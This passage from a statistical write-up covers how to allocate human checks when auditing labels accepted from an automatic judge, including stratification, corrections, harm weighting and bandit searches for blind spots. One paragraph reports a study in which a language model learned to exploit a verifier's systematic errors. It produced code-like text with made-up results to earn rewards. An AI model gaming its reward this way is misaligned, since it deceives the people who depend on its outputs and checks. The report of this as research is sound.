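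On a set of 2,727 document summaries, Fisch and colleagues' method made intervals about 20% narrower than human labels alone, compared with about 10% for ordinary prediction-powered inference (PPI). With 300 human ratings, the method was about as precise as 600 ratings without it. On Chatbot Arena, where the judge's confidence was poorly calibrated, they found that allocating by confidence became "overly aggressive" as the number of labels grew.

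Those comparisons leave out the plain stratified mean, so we can't tell from them whether the strata or the correction produced the gain. The 2026 replays separate the two effects by testing corrections with and without strata. Without score strata, a fitted correction lowered the MSE on the preference data by 5–38%. With ten score strata, even the best possible fixed correction, computed from all the hidden labels, lowered the MSE by only 1.0–5.3% across all 27 combinations. Corrections fitted to the available labels ranged from slightly helpful to harmful. On the preference data, fitting a separate λ in every stratum raised the MSE by 3–9%.

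The correction adds so little because it uses the same information as the strata. In the running example, suppose the judge's score for each label were its group's true error rate. The correlation between score and error would be 0.27, so correcting a simple random audit would lower its variance by about 7%. Proportional stratification would lower it by the same amount. Doing both would lower it no further, because the correction relies on differences in score and every label in a group has the same score. Real scores do differ within each stratum, but only slightly.

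Correction is more useful when the sample already exists and can't be stratified, or when strata must be coarse. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026) show in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* that, with correction, the best allocation of checks favours strata where the judge's mistakes vary most, even if the human labels vary more elsewhere.

Another approach is to use the human labels to measure a second judge's error rates, then have that judge check everything. Choi and colleagues used Rogan and Gladen's correction for reviewer error to work out when this would need fewer human labels than a simple random audit. It needed fewer for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, and for none on MMMU-Pro. They assumed that machine verdicts were free and unlimited, so the real savings would be even smaller.

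### How far this applies to accepted labels

Some replays estimate the quality of answers or people's preferences, where both outcomes are common. Human raters found 29% of answers unsupported even for the best question-answering system. Replays of label audits are closer in purpose to auditing automatically accepted labels, but they also involve many errors. The sample sizes that Lin and colleagues report for the Kenyan wildlife photographs imply that nearly a fifth of the labels were wrong.

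*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of machine-made labels for online shopping, is a better guide to a well-filtered set. Its models agreed on 88.9% of the labels, and an expert audit estimated the error rate of those at 2.37%, compared with 66.8% where the models disagreed. The audit found 12 errors among the agreed labels, all in a sample of 300 that were not unanimous. The published interval accounts for sampling error only in that group, and in effect treats the unanimous labels as perfect. The whole audit covered 400 cases, so it included at most 100 unanimous labels, and finding no errors in 100 labels is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

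Which refinement helps most depends on how rare errors are. When about half the outcomes are positive, a good score can separate mostly positive items from mostly negative ones, so stratification alone removes much of the variance. In the running example, where errors are rare, most of the gain came from unequal allocation, which lowered the variance by 25% compared with proportional allocation. On the preference data, the best possible allocation would have lowered it by only 1–11%. The researchers recommend starting with proportional allocation when no earlier human labels exist. That advice is sound for their data, but an audit of accepted labels loses more precision by following it.

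The AttributedQA replays used 25 checks per stratum, including five in the pilot. That can be enough when a quarter of a stratum's items are wrong, but it is far too few for the error rates near 1% discussed earlier.

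## Auditing high-confidence labels more heavily

Oversampling a group means giving it more than its proportional share of the checks. In the running example, the high-confidence group holds 80% of the accepted labels, so oversampling it would take more than 800 of the 1,000 checks. Neyman allocation gives it only 589, so oversampling can't be justified by a more precise estimate of the overall error rate. The case for it depends on three other claims: nobody will catch the group's errors later, its error rate is the least certain, and its errors do the most harm.

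### Whether anyone will catch the errors later

A project can deal with low-confidence errors by raising its threshold, as Li and colleagues point out, but confident errors stay above it. In the running example, human review of the other two groups would leave all 800 high-confidence errors in place.

But if the threshold stays where it is, nobody reviews accepted labels outside the audit, whatever their confidence. A low-confidence error that the audit misses is then as permanent as a high-confidence one. The first claim is therefore a reason to audit accepted labels more than escalated ones, but not to audit some accepted labels more than others.

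The argument for auditing high-confidence labels more heavily becomes a good one once a project has decided to review everything below the high-confidence group. All the remaining errors are then in the high-confidence group, so all the audit checks should be there too. Gibbs and colleagues' procedure works much like this, with random spot checks above the threshold. But they consider only rules that never audit a more confident decision more often than a less confident one, which excludes oversampling high-confidence decisions.

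But the spot checks can't be too rare. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of machine errors that escape audit differs from its target by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n. Here η controls how fast the threshold moves, γ is the chance of a spot check, and n is the expected number of errors. With 8,100 errors, a 1% spot-check rate adds 1.2 percentage points to this limit, while a 0.1% rate adds 12 points.

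### Whether their rate is the least certain

With 100 checks in each group, the standard error would be 1.0 percentage points for high confidence, 2.4 for medium and 4.0 for low. The high-confidence rate would be the most certain in percentage points but the least certain relative to its size, since the standard errors are 99%, 40% and 20% of the true rates.

The overall error rate is a weighted sum of the groups' rates in percentage points, so the first comparison is the relevant one, and Neyman's formula already accounts for it. Some projects may want the same relative precision for each group's error rate. The number of checks in each group must then be proportional to (1 − p)/p, where p is the group's error rate, which gives 834, 132 and 34 checks. Each group's standard error is then about 34% of its rate. The overall standard error is 0.538 points, slightly larger than in a simple random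 audit.

The claim could also mean that nobody knows the high-confidence rate in advance and that the judge's scores may badly understate it. Choi and colleagues give a bound that needs no assumptions about error rates. If W is each group's share of the labels and n its number of checks, the chance that the estimate is off by ε or more is at most

2 exp(−2ε² / Σ(W²/n)).

Proportional allocation minimizes this bound. With the chance set at 5%, the margin is 4.3 points for proportional allocation and 4.7 for Neyman allocation. A split of 900 checks for the high-confidence group and 50 for each of the others also gives 4.7. These margins are far too wide to report for an error rate of 2.7%, but they give an auditor who knows nothing about the rates a reason to raise the high-confidence group from 589 checks to 800, and no reason to go higher. The half-and-half mix described earlier offers the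 same kind of protection with fewer extra checks.

### Whether they do more harm

Most of the evidence on harm concerns labels used to train other models. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a small model to choose among fixed options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. They corrupted some of its 2,818 training labels and tested it on 1,065 clean items. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points when they replaced 20% of the labels with random wrong options, and by 7.4 points when they instead used the option that models trained on clean labels most often confused with the right one.

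Each figure comes from a single run. In the second kind of error, unlike the first, the wrong labels agree with one another and are plausible mistakes, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. Khan and Misri estimate losses of only 0.1 and 1.3 points at a 3.5% error rate, so errors as rare as those in the running example would probably do limited damage to a model like this one.

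When a judge's verdicts serve as rewards, consistent errors can do much more damage than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic problems with an automatic verifier that rewarded correct answers. Random mistakes by the verifier slowed training but hardly changed the final performance. When the verifier instead accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", performance levelled off too low. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text with made-up results, and its performance fell almost to zero.

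The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. One set of false acceptances caused a collapse, while another with a higher error rate caused only a plateau. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that a model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones. A fixed dataset carries less of this risk because no model is learning to trigger the judge's errors.

None of these experiments varied the judge's confidence. They suggest that consistency makes errors harmful, and confidence is only a rough sign of consistency. A judge with low confidence can still make the same mistake on every article about one topic. An auditor worried about this kind of harm should stratify by topic or type of mistake as well as by confidence.

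*Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, by Maurer and Bennette, also warns against confident errors, but because people take few precautions against them. This reason applies if users see the confidence scores and act on them. If the dataset lists only the labels, users have no reason to trust a high-confidence label more than a low-confidence one.

### What the extra checks cost

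The table compares three ways of dividing 1,000 checks. Standard errors are in percentage points, and the numbers of errors found are averages.

| Allocation (high, medium, low) | Overall standard error | Standard error for high confidence | High-confidence errors found | All errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman (589, 263, 148) | 0.428 | 0.410 | 5.9 | 51 |
| Proportional (800, 150, 50) | 0.494 | 0.352 | 8 | 27 |
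| Heavy oversampling (900, 50, 50) | 0.636 | 0.332 | 9 | 22 |

Moving from proportional allocation to heavy oversampling of high-confidence labels finds one more error among them. It lowers the standard error for that group by 6% but raises the overall standard error by 29%. The overall estimate is then no more precise than one from a simple random audit of 650 labels.

The gain is small because the high-confidence group already gets most of the checks under proportional allocation. Giving it all 1,000 would add only 25%. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of checks, so the group's standard error would fall only from 0.352 to 0.315. Heavy oversampling of this group also removes two thirds of the medium group's checks, which triples the medium group's contribution to the variance.

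Neyman's formula would give the high-confidence group more than 800 checks only if its error rate were above about 8.4%, which is higher than the medium-confidence group's 6%.

### Small groups with many confident errors

Oversampling works much better on a small part of the high-confidence group. Suppose 2,000 of the group's labels come from one type of task, such as recognising satire, and 10% of them are wrong. These labels contain 200 of the group's 800 errors.

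Proportional allocation gives the task 20 checks, which find about two errors on average and none 12% of the time. With 150 checks, the audit finds about 15 errors on average, and the standard error of the task's error rate falls from 6.7 to 2.4 points. This leaves 850 checks instead of 980 for all the other labels, so their standard error rises by about 7% (√(980/850) ≈ 1.07). The overall standard error rises by only 4%, from 0.492 to 0.511, because the task now contributes almost nothing to it.

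Neyman allocation would already oversample this task if it were a separate stratum, giving it 46 checks. Raising that to 150 would increase the overall standard error from 0.410 to 0.427. In both cases, the project learns a lot about a bad task with little loss of overall precision.

It is difficult to know which task to pick. Suppose the high-confidence group consists of 40 task types with 2,000 labels each, and all but the bad one have an error rate of about 0.8%. With 20 checks per task, the bad task shows at least two errors 61% of the time, as do an average of 0.4 of the other 39 tasks. A project could therefore run a proportional audit first, then check another 100 labels from any task with two or more errors.

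### Weighting errors by harm

If some errors really do matter more, the auditor can put that into the allocation directly. Let k be the harm done by one error in a group, so that the average harm per label is Σ Wkp. Its estimate has variance

Σ W²k²S²/n,

where S is the standard deviation of errors in the group, as before. This is the variance that leads to Neyman allocation, with kS in place of S, so the best number of checks is proportional to WkS.

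Suppose a high-confidence error counts three times as much as any other. The products for the three groups are then 0.239, 0.036 and 0.020, which gives 811, 121 and 68 checks. The audit can still estimate the unweighted error rate, but the estimate has a standard error of 0.492 percentage points and 32% more variance than under Neyman allocation.

Proportional allocation estimates this harm almost as precisely as the harm-weighted allocation. The true value is 4.3 units of harm per 100 labels, and the standard error is 0.931 with the harm-weighted allocation, 0.937 with the proportional one and 1.02 with the ordinary Neyman counts. An auditor who believes that confident errors are roughly three times as harmful as other errors can therefore sample in proportion to group size. Giving the high-confidence group 900 checks would make sense only if its errors were more than six times as harmful.

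When each label has its own audit probability, the square-root rule sets that probability in proportion to c√g instead of √g, where g is still the label's chance of being wrong and c is the harm an error in it would do. If two labels are equally likely to be wrong, one with four times the potential harm is therefore four times as likely to be audited.

Harm weights are guesses, but ignoring them is also a guess. A wrong guess raises the variance of the harm estimate by a similar amount in either direction. The variance is 20% above its minimum if the auditor assumes a factor of one when the true factor is three, and 32% above it if the auditor assumes three when the true factor is one.

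### Finding errors to fix

An audit is a poor way to clean a dataset. Under Neyman allocation, it finds about 51 of the 2,700 errors, or 2%. Using all 1,000 checks on the low-confidence group would correct the most labels, because it would find about 200 errors, or one in every five checks. Checking high-confidence labels finds an error only once in 100 checks, so errors in that group would have to be 20 times as harmful as low-confidence errors to justify checking it first.

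*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) relabels two collections of sentences paired with logical formulas. A language model checks each formula, and people first review those with unreadable or doubtful verdicts. They review formulas the model marked correct only if they have time left, because accuracy rises fastest during the early reviews.

A queue ordered by confidence takes a long time to reach a blind spot such as the satire task, even though its error rate is higher than the medium-confidence group's. Finding such blind spots requires information other than confidence.

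*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, by Lakkaraju and colleagues, proposes a search in two stages. It applies to items that a model has assigned to one chosen class with confidence above 0.65, and works as follows:

1. An algorithm divides the items into groups with similar features and similar confidence. Each group has a short description, such as a combination of words or image regions.
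2. An expert checks one random item from every group.
3. The search then computes a score for each group, which is its average payoff so far plus a bonus that is larger for groups with few checks. A payoff is one for an error, minus a charge for the expert's time.
4. The expert checks a random item from the group with the highest score, and the search updates the scores. Older results count for less as a group runs out of unchecked items.

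Procedures like this are called bandit algorithms, after the slot machine, because they repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs. The method assumes that errors cluster and that the clusters can be distinguished using the available features. If errors were scattered at random, it would do no better than random checking.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the search on film and product reviews and on photographs of cats and dogs. The image classifier, mentioned earlier, mistook white dogs for cats because all the dogs in its training data were black. The search often sampled from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and rarely from the white cats. With a budget of 20% of the items, it collected more than random checking and more than a search that started with the least confident predictions.

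Later tests were less favourable. Maurer and Bennette's 2018 paper found that checking the least confident items did better on all four datasets it tried than Bansal and Weld's guided search, which rewards errors spread widely across the data. That result is easy to misread as being about the bandit, which is a different search. To compare the bandit with least-confident checking, Maurer and Bennette divided the number of errors each found by the number that the confidence scores implied. On the cat and dog photographs, the two had about the same ratio.

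The direct evidence against the bandit comes from *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020). They ran five searches 1,000 times on each of three image datasets, with 50 checks per run. Checking the least confident items found more errors than the bandit. The smaller budget may explain part of the difference from the original result, because a bandit has to check every group once before it can start learning. They had also recalibrated their classifiers, which probably made low confidence a better guide to errors.

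A model's least confident predictions should often be wrong, so finding more errors does not necessarily provide more information. On the cat and dog photographs, the bandit and the least-confident search both found errors at almost exactly the rate that the confidence scores implied. A new method altered each image slightly until the classifier changed its answer, then chose the images that had needed unusually little alteration given the classifier's confidence. After 20 checks it had found four times as many errors as the scores implied, and after 50 it had found more than twice as many.

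### Why the finds can't represent other labels

Horvitz–Thompson weights could turn the errors found by a search into an estimate for all the accepted labels only if every label had a known, positive chance of selection. The bandit always checks the group with the highest score, so at each step the labels in all other groups have no chance of selection. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026) note in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* that inverse-probability weighting therefore doesn't apply to such rules.

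Using the search's results to estimate each group's error rate separately doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a search checks one label in a group and checks a second only if the first was wrong. In a group with a 20% error rate, the observed rate is zero 80% of the time and averages 60% the other 20% of the time. The overall average is therefore 12%, well below the true rate. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) attributes this bias to giving more checks only to groups that look bad, the same asymmetry as in the zero-error trap.

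This bias can fade very slowly. Wang and colleagues prove that under UCB1, a common bandit rule, the bias, measured in standard errors, shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log T), where T is the total number of checks. Going from 1,000 checks to a million would reduce it by only about 30%. If a single group has the highest payoff, the bias for that group is much smaller.

The bias can also be upward. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that choosing which group to report after seeing the data, or stopping when the results look high, inflates the average. In the example with 40 task types, the satire task is flagged when its first 20 checks contain at least two errors. When that happens, its observed error rate averages 14%, but its true rate is 10%. The project should therefore estimate the task's error rate from the second round of checks alone.

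### Splitting the budget

Tax authorities have the same two aims. The US Internal Revenue Service audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and separately audits returns that look suspicious. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They replayed the random audits from 2006 to 2014, selecting 600 returns a year.

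Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, predicts how much unpaid tax each return hides and groups the returns by that prediction. It samples returns at random, with higher probabilities for the riskier groups. Because these probabilities are known, Horvitz–Thompson weights give an unbiased estimate. The table shows the main results, with bias and scatter as percentages of the true average. The small biases in the first four rows are due to chance over 20 runs.

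| How returns were chosen and used | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Scatter (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7m | 1.5 | 14.7 |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, stronger targeting | $41.5m | 0.4 | 31.0 |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, weaker targeting | $40.5m | 0.6 | 24.5 |
| Random and targeted, estimate from the random part only | $41.3m | 4.3 | 37.4 |
| Random and targeted, estimate from a model fitted to both | $41.3m | 6.1 | 7.5 |
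| All targeted, estimate from a model | $43.6m | 16.4 | 8.8 |

With weaker targeting, the combined design found 3.2 times as much unpaid tax as random audits, but its estimates varied 1.7 times as much. It was still more precise than a design that kept a small random sample separate. The method in the fifth row has the smallest total error, but its bias is not guaranteed to stay small in another year, and Henderson and colleagues consider the lack of a guarantee unacceptable for many public uses. Someone auditing whether a judge is trustworthy has a similar reason to avoid estimates that depend on a model being right.

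A label audit can combine the aims in the same way. Giving the three confidence groups 390, 300 and 310 checks finds about 84 errors, with a standard error of 0.467 points. Separating the aims, with 800 checks under Neyman allocation and another 200 on low-confidence labels, finds about 81 errors. Only the 800 checks are then used for the estimate, which has a standard error of 0.478 points. The combined design is slightly better on both measures because all 1,000 checks contribute to the estimate.

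When a bandit algorithm or an expert following hunches chooses which labels to check, the selection probabilities are unknown, so those checks need a separate allocation. Moving a fraction f of the checks to this kind of search multiplies the standard error by about 1/√(1 − f). Moving a tenth of the checks raises the standard error by about 5%, and moving a fifth raises it by about 12%, which seems acceptable if the project team suspects blind spots.

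The search should come before the random audit. If the project checks 200 labels in the search and finds 20 errors, it sets those 200 aside and draws the random audit from the other 99,800. The estimated number of errors in the original set is then 20 plus the weighted estimate for the rest. This total is unbiased however the project chose the 200 labels, because they aren't used to estimate errors in the others. If the search turns up a task with many errors, the project can make that task a stratum before drawing the audit and check as many of its labels as necessary.
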